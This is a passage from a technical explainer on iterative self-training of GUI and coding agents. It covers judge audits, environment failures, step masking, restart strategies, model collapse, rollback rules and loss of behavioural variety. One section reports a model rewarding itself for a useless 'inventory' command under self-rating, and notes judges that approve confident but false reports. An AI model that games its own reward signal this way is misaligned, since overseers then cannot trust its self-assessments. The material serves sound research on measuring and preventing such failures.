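Developers can measure these errors by checking a sample of attempts by hand. For *CUA-Universe*, three annotators labelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected attempts from each of 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 accepted attempts, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes.

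That 99% comes from a setting where the judge accepted about half of all attempts, so it may not hold for harder tasks. In *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates phones and computers, human annotators confirmed 96% of the judge's acceptances, but the judge also accepted 17 of the 166 attempts they thought had failed. With the same error rates on tasks where a tenth of attempts succeed, about half the kept attempts would be failures. The judge may be somewhat better than this suggests, because when it disagreed with the annotators, expert reviewers sided with it more often than with them.

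An audit should therefore sample by difficulty:

1. Sort tasks into bands by their latest pass rate, such as below 10%, 10–50% and above 50%.
2. Draw accepted and rejected attempts at random from each band, with extra accepted ones from the hardest band.
3. Have two people label each attempt without seeing the gate's decision, and a third settle disagreements.
4. Calculate the bad share of accepted attempts in each band, then weight the bands by their share of the training data to get an overall figure.
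5. Repeat the audit as training proceeds, because a new policy makes new kinds of mistakes.

A small sample leaves the error rate among accepted attempts quite uncertain. If 30 sampled attempts contain no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, and even 100 clean attempts rule out only rates above about 3%. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that its model verifier agreed with people on 87 of 100 audited synthetic trajectories (95% confidence interval 79% to 92%).

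Human labels contain mistakes too. After annotators had labelled attempts on their own, Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure, because the reasoning revealed a problem they had missed. It makes sense to collect independent labels first and show people the gate's evidence afterwards.

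### Separating agent failures from broken environments

Sometimes an attempt fails because a virtual machine crashes or a website blocks the agent. In a filtering loop, this wastes the attempt and makes the task look harder than it is, so a curriculum may drop the task. GRPO is more vulnerable because it makes the agent's actions in that attempt less likely, even if they were all correct.

The remedy is to give such attempts their own label. Dong and colleagues sorted recorded failures into real agent failures, successes the checker had missed, broken tasks and unclear cases. AssistantBench uses the live web, and five of the 23 failures they examined from it were tasks broken by problems such as search engine errors and CAPTCHAs. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

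The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes an automatic judge that classifies each attempt on more than 100 physical phones as a success, an agent failure or an environment failure. The system stops using faulty phones until someone has inspected them. A network fault and a wrong tap can look similar on screen, and the judge identified only 19 of the 29 environment failures that human annotators found. It classified nine of the others as agent failures.

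Software logs are often clearer than screenshots. Developers can log crashes, server errors and lost connections, then rerun the affected attempts. But if the agent caused the crash, the attempt should still count as a failure. Developers can also run a known solution to each task before a round begins, and look for machines with unusually high failure rates.

### Judges that share the agent's mistakes

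The agent's own model is a convenient judge, but it is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. Suppose a user asks for a refundable ticket and the agent books a "changeable" one because it treats the two words as synonyms. A judge with the same weights will probably approve the booking. Fine-tuning on the attempt then strengthens the mistake, and if the updated model also becomes the new judge, it will be even more likely to approve the next such booking. A majority vote over several judgements does not help, because they all contain the same error.

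Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, measured this kind of bias in a text game about cooking. They trained Llama 3 8B with PPO, using both the game's score and the model's own ratings of its steps as rewards. The model rated 81% of its "inventory" commands as useful, although the command only lists what the agent is carrying. The command made up 8.5% of the model's actions before training and 24.3% after.

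The researchers then added a reward for self-ratings that agreed with the game's score. It was highest when the two differed by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowest when they differed by 0.6 or more. With this correction, the inventory command fell to 14.3% of actions and average task completion was 34.7%. Without it, completion was 28.5%, barely above the 27.9% from the game's score alone. This was reinforcement learning with a rating for every step, so the results do not show how much damage a biased judge would do in a filtering loop. But the bias grew even though the true score was part of the reward, and a filter based only on the model's own judgement would have no true score to limit the bias.

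Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and rank evaluators from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that self-improvement tends to be stronger with higher-ranked evaluators, and they link self-confirming loops to weak ones.

A judge from a different model family should share fewer weaknesses with the agent. *CUA-Universe* describes collecting attempts with Kimi K2.5, judging them with GPT-5.4 and training Qwen3.5-9B. Different models can still share a weakness, such as trusting a confident final report, so the kind of evidence the judge uses also matters. Rosset and colleagues' verifier writes its criteria before it sees the attempt, because models that wrote criteria and scored the attempt together tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done. It also scores each attempt with and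 without screenshots, which helps expose claims that the screenshots do not support.

### Keeping the good steps of failed attempts

Slinko and colleagues designed Step Rejection Fine-Tuning to use the sound steps that make up most of a failed run. A critic model labels each step, and harmful steps get a weight of 0 in training while all others get a weight of 1. The harmful steps stay in the context, so the student model can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

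They tested the method by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a stronger teacher's attempts to fix software issues. "Masked" means harmful steps had a weight of 0.

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs, masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| Both sets, unmasked | 28.5% |
| Both sets, only failed runs masked | 32.2% |
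| Both sets, all runs masked | 29.4% |

The method resolved 1.3 percentage points more issues than training on successes alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. This is a small gain, since models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by about 1.1 points. The share of issues solved at least once in seven attempts stayed at 45.8%. Labelling the failed runs cost $660.

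Masking steps in successful runs made the results worse, perhaps because the critic was instructed to imagine the shortest correct solution and mark departures from it as harmful. It could therefore penalise a sensible but unexpected route that worked.

The table also shows that training on failed runs alone produced most of the improvement. The student learned mainly from the teacher's general way of working, and choosing the right runs added comparatively little. An agent training on its own attempts has no better teacher to imitate, so it depends much more on the gate.

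Zhou and colleagues use a simpler rule for phone agents. A judge finds the first wrong action in a failed attempt, and the agent trains on every step before it. If the first mistake comes at step 20, the first 19 steps are kept. However, the data then contains far more beginnings than endings. If a tenth of attempts succeed and the rest go wrong halfway, the agent trains on ten examples of starting a task for every example of finishing one. It also gets no practice at recovering from mistakes, because the data stops before the first one.

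The approach in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, from the same team, fills some of these gaps. Its judge keeps three kinds of material from both successful and failed attempts:

- the longest unbroken stretches of steps that advance the task
- the first step of each attempt to reconsider or explore
- the steps that lead from a mistake back to a workable path

Keeping only the first step of an exploration preserves the decision to reconsider without including a long and possibly useless search. The team found that training on data selected this way worked at least as well as training on complete attempts that had passed programmed checks. They still use programmed checks for reinforcement learning, which needs a more precise reward.

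### Correcting a failure with a success

Lin and colleagues' UI-Voyager uses successful attempts to correct failed ones, without a critic model. When an agent tries the same task several times, two attempts often reach the same screen and then take different actions, which the researchers call a fork point. In one maze task, both attempts reached the same position at step 12. The failed attempt then pressed "Right" into a wall, while the successful one pressed "Down".

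The method takes the shortest successful attempt as the teacher and looks for its screens in the failed attempts. It removes the status bar from each screenshot, shrinks the image, converts it to greyscale and measures its similarity to the others. A match counts as a fork only if the next screens differ, and matches must follow the order of the steps in both attempts. For each fork, it builds a training example from the failed attempt's history and the successful attempt's reasoning and action.

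The experiment started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that, after several rounds of filtering, already succeeded on 73.2% of AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. Training on fork points raised its success rate to 81.0%, while GRPO and PPO, starting from the same model, levelled off at about 76%. GRPO penalizes every action in a failed attempt equally, whereas training on fork points teaches the agent where it could have acted differently and what to do instead. This is good evidence that more precise credit assignment helps, but the training tasks were variations on the benchmark's own templates, so it is unclear how well the advantage carries over to unfamiliar apps.

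Both routes at a fork may be sound, with the failed attempt's real mistake coming later. In that case, training only teaches the agent to prefer the teacher's route. Two attempts can also reach identical screens with different histories. If the successful agent had already copied an address and the failed one had not, "paste" would be the right action for only one of them. Lin and colleagues note that animations, blinking cursors and pop-up messages can make the same state look different, so they suggest comparing several consecutive frames and using the text on the screen as well.

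The method also needs at least one success per task, so it cannot help with tasks the agent has never solved.

### Choosing what to train on within a success

The usual practice is to train only on the agent's reasoning and actions, and keep the environment's outputs as context. If a web page takes up 900 tokens and the agent's response 100, then with training on everything, 90% of the tokens the model learns to predict would come from the web page. Training on everything could also teach the agent to make up the environment's outputs instead of waiting for them.

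When an attempt involves two models, the choice of which steps to train on can matter even more. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a student model start a software task and had a stronger model take over at a random point. They kept runs that passed the unit tests and trained the student only on the stronger model's steps. They also removed runs with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

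| Training | 7B student, SWE-bench Lite | 32B student, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Full method | 17% | 40.0% |
| Student's own steps included | 17% | 31.8% |
| Repetitive runs included | 11% | 36.4% |

For the larger student, also training on its own steps removed almost all of the gain. Repetitive runs made up only 8.5% of the smaller model's data and 3.6% of the larger model's, and all of them had passed the tests, but including them lowered performance by 6 and 3.6 points respectively. These runs do so much harm because they contain long series of nearly identical actions, and training makes all of those actions more likely.

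Lauffer and colleagues also trained the students only on their own successful runs, after applying the same filters. The smaller model improved little if at all, and the larger one became much worse. But Golubev and colleagues improved a 72-billion-parameter model on similar tasks by training it on its own successes. The results may differ because Lauffer and colleagues' students had already learned from a stronger model, so their own attempts were poorer examples than the stronger model's.

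Duplicate attempts can also unbalance the data. Ten successes that differ only in wording contain little more information than one, but they count ten times in training. Lauffer and colleagues found that too many trajectories from one software task worsened results. Developers can remove near-duplicates by comparing sequences of actions and ignoring small differences in the reasoning.

Shorter successful attempts usually contain fewer detours, so they tend to be better examples. Comparing lengths makes sense only within a task, because keeping the shortest attempts overall would favour easy tasks. Even within a task, the shortest attempt may have succeeded through a lucky guess, or skipped a useful check or a request for confirmation. A more cautious rule is to drop only successes that are much longer than the others for the same task, and to keep several different routes among the rest.

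## Running several rounds and knowing when to stop

After a round of fine-tuning, developers decide whether to train the new model further or go back to the original, whether to discard the trajectories kept so far or add to them, and whether to reuse the same tasks or find new ones. These choices largely determine how many rounds are worth running.

### Continue from the latest model or restart

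Each round can fine-tune either the latest model or the original one. In both cases, the training data are the latest model's new successful attempts. If each round restarts from the original model, what the model learned in one round carries over to the next only through those attempts.

Singh and colleagues restart from the base model in every round of ReST-EM to limit drift from it and overfitting to the training tasks. They compared this with continuing from the latest model, using a PaLM 2 model and APPS, a collection of programming problems. Both approaches scored similarly on APPS, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark not used in training. This is a single comparison on short programs, but the result has a plausible explanation. Every fine-tuning run also causes changes unrelated to the task, such as making the model copy the phrasing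 of whichever examples happened to pass. If training continues from the latest model, these changes build up in its parameters. Restarting discards them unless they also appear in the trajectories.

Yu and colleagues start each round of fine-tuning CUA-Master from the same Qwen3.5-27B model to guard against what they call "optimization drift". Restarting requires more training. Their three rounds added about 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks with trajectories, and each round trained on everything collected so far. This adds up to about 279,000 training examples, compared with 115,000 if each round had continued from the last model and used only the new data. For agents, the extra training is usually acceptable because collecting attempts tends to take more resources than fine-tuning on them.

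Restarting doesn't protect against drift in the data. If the latest model always looks for potatoes in the fridge, every trajectory it produces will contain that habit, and the restarted model will learn it.

### Replace the old data or add to it

ReST-EM trains each round only on the successes from that round. This can work because the model attempts every training problem again in each round, 32 times in mathematics and 64 times in programming. An agent loop that can make only a few attempts per task may solve a task in round one and miss it in round two. If it also restarts from the original model, the new model trains on no successful attempt at that task.

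Research on "model collapse" gives another reason to keep old data. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. Quality declined, and rare content disappeared first. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models kept getting worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but did not collapse when it was added to the original data and all previous output.

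To see why, suppose an agent uses two equally good routes half the time each. Each round collects 100 new trajectories, and the trained model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data. By chance, the first 100 might split 54 to 46. If each new batch replaces the old data, the next round starts from that split and chance shifts it again. The typical deviation from an even split is about 15 points after ten rounds and 31 after fifty, and eventually one route disappears. If the old data is kept, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and the typical deviation levels off at about 6 points.

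Those experiments trained on unfiltered output. A gate removes mistakes that cause failure, so they don't accumulate from one round to the next. But it doesn't protect qualities it doesn't measure. Both routes in the example pass, so the gate does nothing to keep either in use.

The gate is also a reason to discard old data, which comes from weaker versions of the agent. Suppose two strategies start out equally common, and one passes 90% of the time and the other 50%. If each round trains only on its own successes, the odds rule implies that the weaker strategy falls to 5% of attempts after five rounds. If the training set instead keeps an equal number of successes from every round, the weaker strategy still makes up 22% of attempts. Keeping old data therefore preserves variety but slows the removal of bad habits.

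A compromise is to keep a few recent successes for each task. In the reinforcement learning stage of MAI-UI, their phone agent, Zhou and colleagues store the eight most recent successes per task and reuse them when a group of new attempts all fail. A filtering loop could use the same limit and keep older trajectories only for tasks that the latest model failed to solve.

### Reuse tasks or bring new ones

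A model trained repeatedly on the same tasks eventually learns their answers. Singh and colleagues trained on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but most of the improvement on the MATH test problems came in the first round. Scores on the APPS test problems and on HumanEval fell in the second round. The researchers suspect overfitting, which would affect the smaller APPS dataset more.

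The gate can't detect this kind of overfitting. If an agent has memorised that the potato in one kitchen is in the third cupboard, it will go straight there and pass. The trajectory then enters the training data and strengthens the memory. A rising pass rate on the training tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agent is getting better at searching.

The more new tasks differ from old ones, the less useful memorised answers become. Lin and colleagues gave UI-Voyager new tasks in each round by changing dates, quantities and file names in existing templates. The agent can't reuse an exact answer, but it can still take the same route through the app. Zhou and colleagues also replace the main objects in a task, but keep the same scenario and apps. Yu and colleagues go further and use the agent's failures to choose which applications and subjects to collect tasks for next. After their first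 round, they increased the share of tasks in software development, science and general productivity, and reduced the initial emphasis on business and administration.

### What repeated rounds have delivered

The simplest alternative to several rounds is one large round. Singh and colleagues tested this on MATH with their largest model by collecting three times as many solutions from the original model and fine-tuning on them once. This gave an accuracy of 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two rounds of the ordinary loop and 41.9% after three. Three rounds use about as many samples as the large one, so the extra 1.6 points came from sampling with an improved model, though the advantage may be partly noise. In another of the team's experiments, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000, which suggests that results varied between training runs.

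In the same experiments, training the model on one of its own correct solutions to each of about 5,000 questions worked better than training it on one human solution to each. A smaller PaLM 2 model, however, learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own.

UI-Voyager improved much more, with its success rate on AndroidWorld rising from 37% to 73% in three rounds of filtering. Only the later rounds were self-training. In the first, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on trajectories from several sizes of the model, so part of the gain came from larger models.

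Larger models probably don't explain all of it. Zhou and colleagues list AndroidWorld scores of 57.3% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 63.7% for the 235-billion-parameter version, both below UI-Voyager's 73%. But a student can outperform its teacher when it trains only on the teacher's successes, so the later rounds may not be the reason for UI-Voyager's higher score. UI-Voyager also practised on variations of the benchmark's templates, which the other models may not have done.

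CUA-Master was trained with three rounds of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Over the full training, its score rose from 54.6 to 80.2 on OSWorld Verified and from 13.5 to 43.9 on WeaveBench, which mixes screen operation with typed commands. On two harder benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam, reinforcement learning alone added about 15 points each, roughly two fifths of the total gain on the first and three fifths on the second.

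Yu and colleagues also tested how much the loop depended on the annotator, a second model that creates tasks, labels actions and diagnoses failures. Stronger annotators produced larger gains. When the model from each round served as the annotator for the next, performance still improved, but they describe these gains as "relatively limited". This is good evidence that a stronger annotator contributed a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the value of the agent's own trajectories, because changing the annotator also changes the tasks, labels and feedback.

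Three other projects combine self-generated data with different kinds of help. In each round of MAI-UI, for example, Zhou and colleagues mix the agent's filtered attempts with new trajectories from people and other agents.

*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a larger cycle. Attempts that pass a check join the fine-tuning data, and those that fail go into an earlier stage of training meant to give the model broad knowledge. The developers then retrain the model through both stages and reinforcement learning. Human annotators also supervise some attempts as they happen. At each step the model proposes actions, and the annotator accepts one or enters a better one. The resulting data covers situations the current model gets into, including its own mistakes, but the corrections come from the annotators.

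In *Mobile-Agent-v3*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the model GUI-Owl on its own attempts after judges had checked both the individual steps and the whole trajectory. For difficult tasks, the system takes a correct trajectory made by a person or a model, summarises the essential steps and gives them to the agent as guidance.

| Project | Score before and after | Training between the two scores | Help from outside the model |
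|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Voyager | AndroidWorld: 37% to 73% | Three rounds of filtering | Larger models in round one, new task variants |
| CUA-Master | OSWorld Verified: 54.6 to 80.2 | Three rounds of fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Stronger annotator, tutorial videos, new tasks |
| MAI-UI, 8B | AndroidWorld: 47.6% to 70.7% | Repeated fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Human demonstrations, other agents, new tasks |
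| UI-TARS-2 | AndroidWorld: 64.2% (UI-TARS-1.5) to 73.3% | Repeated cycles of all training stages, from a different base model | Human demonstrations and live corrections |
| GUI-Owl, 7B | AndroidWorld: 66.4% after training | Repeated fine-tuning and other training data | Human or model guidance on hard tasks |

None of these scores measures what an agent gains from its own successes alone. UI-Voyager's comes closest, but its first round used other models. The projects show that loops with fresh tasks and outside help can produce large gains, but they give little reason to expect the same from a closed loop that repeats one set of tasks.

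### Why the gains shrink

According to Zhou and colleagues, training on the agent's own filtered attempts helps close the gap between pass@1 and pass@k, while new trajectories from people and other agents raise pass@k. Filtering therefore mainly makes the agent more reliable at tasks it can already solve occasionally.

Suppose an agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks, solves 20 of them half the time and another 20 a tenth of the time, and never solves the last 20. Its pass@1 is 52%. With 16 attempts per task, it solves about 76% of the tasks at least once. If training doesn't make any of the last 20 tasks solvable, a filtering loop can gain at most about 24 points, the gap between these two figures. If each round closes half the remaining gap, the first adds 12 points, the second 6 and the third 3, so gains can shrink every round even when nothing is wrong with the loop.

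Training can raise the limit. After training, UI-Voyager solved more tasks within k attempts at every value of k that Lin and colleagues measured, and so did the larger ReST-EM model, perhaps because what the models learned from some tasks helped with others. However, ReST-EM's improvement was usually largest at k = 1, and Singh and colleagues caution that the method may not fully close the gap to pass@k when k is large.

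Measuring the gap between pass@1 and pass@k after each round can help developers decide what to change. It is sensible to set k to the number of attempts the loop makes per task, because pass@k then estimates the fraction of tasks that will yield any training data. If pass@1 is almost as high as pass@k, another round on the same tasks will add little, and the agent needs new tasks, hints or demonstrations. If the gap is still wide but pass@1 has stopped rising, the agent is still finding successes, but training isn't making them more common. The cause could be a faulty gate, too much weight on easy tasks or overfitting.

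### When a run improves and then collapses

Further training can also erase earlier gains. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Jianzhe Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with an automatic pass-or-fail grader. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the type of problem and the objective stayed the same. According to Lin, training first strengthened useful behaviour, then made the model depend on a narrow set of patterns and lose broader programming skills.

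That curve comes from one run with one random seed. Lin also ran shorter experiments with several seeds, each with ten consecutive training periods of 20 steps. Under the early-stopping rule, each period started from the previous period's best checkpoint and lasted three steps longer than the previous period had taken to reach its peak, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. The table shows pass@1 at the end of the tenth period.

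| Update rule | Control | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | 11.8% | 5.2 to 18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE | Early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1 to 28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | None | 20.7% | 15.7 to 25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO | Early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0 to 28.1 | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the average final score, although the intervals overlap and the samples are small. Scores still fell within a period under GRPO, by an average of 16.5 points from peak to end, compared with 17.6 under REINFORCE. Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two seeds by about 3 points each, but the third ended at zero, even though it had scored 33–34% at the end of each of the two previous periods.

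The declines were often abrupt. With REINFORCE and no control, about 78% of the fall from peak to end typically happened in a single step, usually late in the period. A developer who tests only at the end of a round would see the decline but might have no good checkpoint to return to.

A KL anchor did not help in Lin's preliminary experiment, which had three consecutive periods of 50 steps. The model ended the periods at 7%, 10% and 8% with a strong anchor, and at 6%, 75% and 22% without one. This seems to conflict with the CANOPY experiments, where an anchor prevented a late stall. The choice of reference model may explain the difference. CANOPY's anchor held the agent close to the original model, whereas Lin reports that the anchor in the preliminary experiment tied each new period to the damaged model left by the last one.

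These results may not carry over directly to an agent loop. The model wrote a single program per problem instead of acting over many steps, and it was trained with policy gradient updates on fresh samples, not in a few large rounds of filtering. The two training methods are still closely related, since REINFORCE without a baseline also learns only from successes. The main difference is that Lin's runs kept updating the same model, while ReST-EM and CUA-Master go back to the original model.

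The measurements are also noisy. In the preliminary experiment, pass@1 peaked at 94% or higher in every period, which suggests that each score came from a small number of problems. The highest of many noisy scores is usually higher than the model's true accuracy, so some of the fall from peak to end would appear even if the model had not changed. The same problem affects Lin's test of starting checkpoints. A new 20-step run from the peak of the long curve ended at 81% and one from after the collapse ended at 0%, but their averages over all 20 steps were 27% and 24%.

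The results don't make clear whether training improved the model overall. On one set of held-out Python problems, the untrained model scored 25.0%, and the average after five periods of plain REINFORCE was 12.3%. On a different held-out set, models trained for five periods with the same method averaged 41.5%, higher than an untrained model with 32 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that scores can fall sharply during training, but weaker evidence about which remedy works best.

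### A stopping and rollback rule

Developers should choose a stopping rule before the first round, because an encouraging score makes it easy to justify another round. They should apply the rule to scores on tasks that never enter training, and keep a separate test set that they use only once, at the end.

1. Save checkpoints several times during each round and test them on held-out tasks. Singh and colleagues similarly end each fine-tuning run when the reward on a validation set stops improving.
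2. Test the best checkpoint again with fresh attempts, since its first score was partly luck.
3. Compare it with the last accepted model on the same tasks. Accept it only if pass@1 has risen by more than the measurement noise, pass@k has not fallen noticeably, and other abilities and safety tests are intact.
4. If it fails, return to the last accepted model, remove the rejected round's trajectories from the training data, and change something before trying again.
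5. Stop after two rejections in a row.

Removing a rejected round's trajectories from the training set matters most when each round starts training from the original model. In that setup, going back to an earlier checkpoint changes only which model makes the next attempts. The next model will still learn from the rejected round's data if it stays in the training set.

The size of the test determines how small a gain the rule can detect. With 400 tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a gain of 3 points could easily be chance. Making several attempts per task and comparing both models on the same tasks reduces the noise.

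The figures below are invented. Suppose the developers estimate that the difference between two models has a standard error of 1.5 points. They accept a new model only if its held-out pass@1 is at least 3 points higher than the last accepted model's. They also reject any model whose pass@16 is more than 3 points below the last accepted model's, or whose score on unrelated tasks is more than 2 points below the original model's. All the models pass the safety tests.

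| Model (invented figures) | Pass@1, training tasks | Pass@1, held-out tasks | Pass@16, held-out tasks | Unrelated tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 40% | 70% | 62% | |
| Round 1 | 60% | 52% | 73% | 62% | Accept |
| Round 2 | 74% | 59% | 74% | 61% | Accept |
| Round 3 | 86% | 61% | 67% | 58% | Reject, return to round 2 |
| Round 4, new tasks | 71% | 61% | 75% | 61% | Reject, stop |

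Two changes suggest that the agent has overfitted to the training tasks by round 3. Its pass@16 has dropped by 7 points, so it solves fewer tasks when given 16 attempts at each, and its score on unrelated tasks has fallen by 4 points since the start. A developer who looked only at the training pass rate and held-out pass@1 would probably keep round 3, because it has the highest training pass rate and a slightly better pass@1 than round 2.

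The developers return to the round 2 model, delete the trajectories collected in round 3 and use the round 2 model to attempt a new set of tasks. The resulting model avoids the damage, but its 2-point gain is too small to distinguish from noise, so they reject it. After two rejections in a row, they stop and measure the round 2 model once on the final test set.

The round 2 model's pass@16 is still 15 points higher than its pass@1, so there is room for improvement that this loop isn't using. Before collecting more data of the same kind, the developers could audit the gate, train on individual steps or switch to reinforcement learning, as Yu and colleagues did when the gains from fine-tuning levelled off.

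## Detecting and limiting narrowing

Repeated rounds of training narrow an agent's behaviour in two ways. Keeping only successful attempts favours the strategy that passes most often across all tasks, even though a rarer strategy may be the only one that works on some of them. A strategy that works as well as the others can also disappear by chance when samples are small.

### Strategies lost to selection

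Suppose an agent has time to search either the fridge or the cupboards for a potato, but not both. The potato is in the fridge in eight kitchens out of ten and in the cupboards in the other two, and the agent can't tell in advance which kitchens are which. At first it chooses each place half the time, so it succeeds in 50% of attempts, and eight attempts at any one kitchen almost always include a success.

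Searching the fridge passes the filter four times as often as searching the cupboards, so by the odds rule, each round of filtering quadruples the odds that the agent searches the fridge. After three rounds, it searches the cupboards in only 1.5% of attempts. Its overall success rate has risen to 79%, but when the potato is in a cupboard, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts has fallen to 12%.

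An agent that gets only one attempt should always try the fridge. Losing the cupboard search matters if users can retry failed tasks, if the agent moves to homes where people keep potatoes in cupboards, or if the next training round needs successes from kitchens where the potato is in a cupboard.

### Strategies lost to chance

Now suppose every strategy passes equally often. Let q_i be the share of attempts that use strategy i, and measure variety as

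V = 1 − Σ q_i²

This is the chance that two randomly chosen attempts use different strategies. Developers keep N successes and refit the model so that it exactly reproduces their proportions. The new share of strategy i equals q_i on average, with variance q_i(1 − q_i)/N. An average square is the squared mean plus the variance, so the new share squared averages q_i² + q_i(1 − q_i)/N. Summing over all strategies, and using the fact that Σ q_i(1 − q_i) = V, gives

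average new V = V − V/N = (1 − 1/N) · V

Each round removes on average 1/N of the remaining variety, where N is the number of kept successes, a result that Zenil and colleagues use to isolate one cause of model collapse. If new data fully replaces the old, ten rounds leave about 26% of the variety with eight kept successes per round (0.875 to the power 10), and about 90% with 100. Rare strategies are the most likely to be lost. A strategy that appears in 10% of successes has a 43% chance of being absent from a sample of eight, and a model fit exactly to that sample cannot recover it.

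Real loops differ from this calculation in several ways. A strategy such as "read the file before editing it" appears in many tasks, so a training set with eight successes from each of 1,000 tasks may contain it thousands of times. The calculation is most relevant to choices specific to one task. Fine-tuning also doesn't fit the data exactly, and a neural network gives some probability to actions missing from its latest data. But N near-identical attempts carry less information than N independent ones, and a real gate adds selection on top of chance.

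Variety can rise by one measure while falling by another. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the last generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the first, but the chance that two randomly chosen words matched had fallen by almost half. The model had lost rare words but used the remaining ones more evenly.

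The result depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Below about 0.93, all the measures fell, and above about 1.04, they all rose. These thresholds probably don't apply to agents, because the text wasn't filtered by a success gate and the model had only 124 million parameters. But the distinction between the measures still applies, since an agent could lose three rare routes through an app while dividing its attempts more evenly between the two that remain.

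### Why pass@1 hides narrowing

An agent that solves each of ten tasks 30% of the time might, after training, solve six of them 90% of the time and never solve the other four.

| Attempts per task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 54% |
| 2 | 51% | 59% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 8 | 94% | 60% |

A developer who tests only single attempts sees a gain of 24 points. With three or more attempts, the original agent solves more tasks.

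Pass@k can reveal this kind of loss. To estimate it, developers make n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. Two successes in 16 attempts give a pass@8 of 77%. Pass@k doesn't show whether an agent knows one route or five, and when k is large it gives full credit for a single lucky success.

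### What the other measures add

A running count of the tasks the agent has ever solved shows whether training is still reaching new ones. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares this count during reinforcement learning with the count from sampling the original model equally often. The model in training eventually solved fewer questions, which would not happen if learning on each question were independent. Its responses also became less varied on questions it had not solved, so habits learned from solved questions apparently spread to unsolved ones.

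Developers should split the count of solved tasks by each task's starting pass rate, since newly solved easy tasks can hide the loss of hard ones. They also need a separate count for the latest round, because a running total still includes tasks that the agent can no longer solve.

Counting an agent's distinct strategies shows how varied its successes are, provided the count ignores superficial differences. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains another model and keeps the edits that improve a score. Over 500 iterations, the wording of the edits stayed as varied as before. But when the researchers summarised the purpose of each edit and grouped similar summaries, the number of groups fell by 50–70%. The loop never updated the weights of the model proposing the edits, so selecting successes can narrow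 behaviour even without fine-tuning. Developers can similarly group an agent's successful attempts by which tools or pages it uses and in what order. The count depends on how finely they divide the groups.

Some of the variety an agent loses in training is just mistakes it no longer makes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much of the loss remained among correct answers. The share was 83% on an instruction-following test, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another. Comparing only successful attempts from before and after training keeps a developer from mistaking a drop in errors for narrowing.

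Recording entropy takes little extra computation because the model already computes the probability of each token as it samples. Low entropy can indicate that an agent is repeating the same actions, but entropy also falls when an agent has learned the right action, and it can stay high when the agent rewords the same plan.

Tests in unseen environments can reveal losses that measurements on the training tasks can't. In *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), after reinforcement learning, 18 open models scored an average of 2.9 points higher in the areas they had trained on and 3.2 points lower elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One model trained on code gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on other subjects, while another gained both inside and outside its training area. A low score in a new environment doesn't show why the model did badly. It may have lost a strategy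 or just be unfamiliar with the answer format.

### Reasoning that repeats itself or ignores the task

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed narrowing while training small Qwen models with PPO and GRPO on three simple games and on WebShop. In one game, the agent chose between two options named after professions. Early in training, its reasoning about what the names might imply about risk and reward varied, but later it repeated the same phrases. The paper calls this the "echo trap", in which training reinforces a few rewarded lines of reasoning until the agent produces little else.

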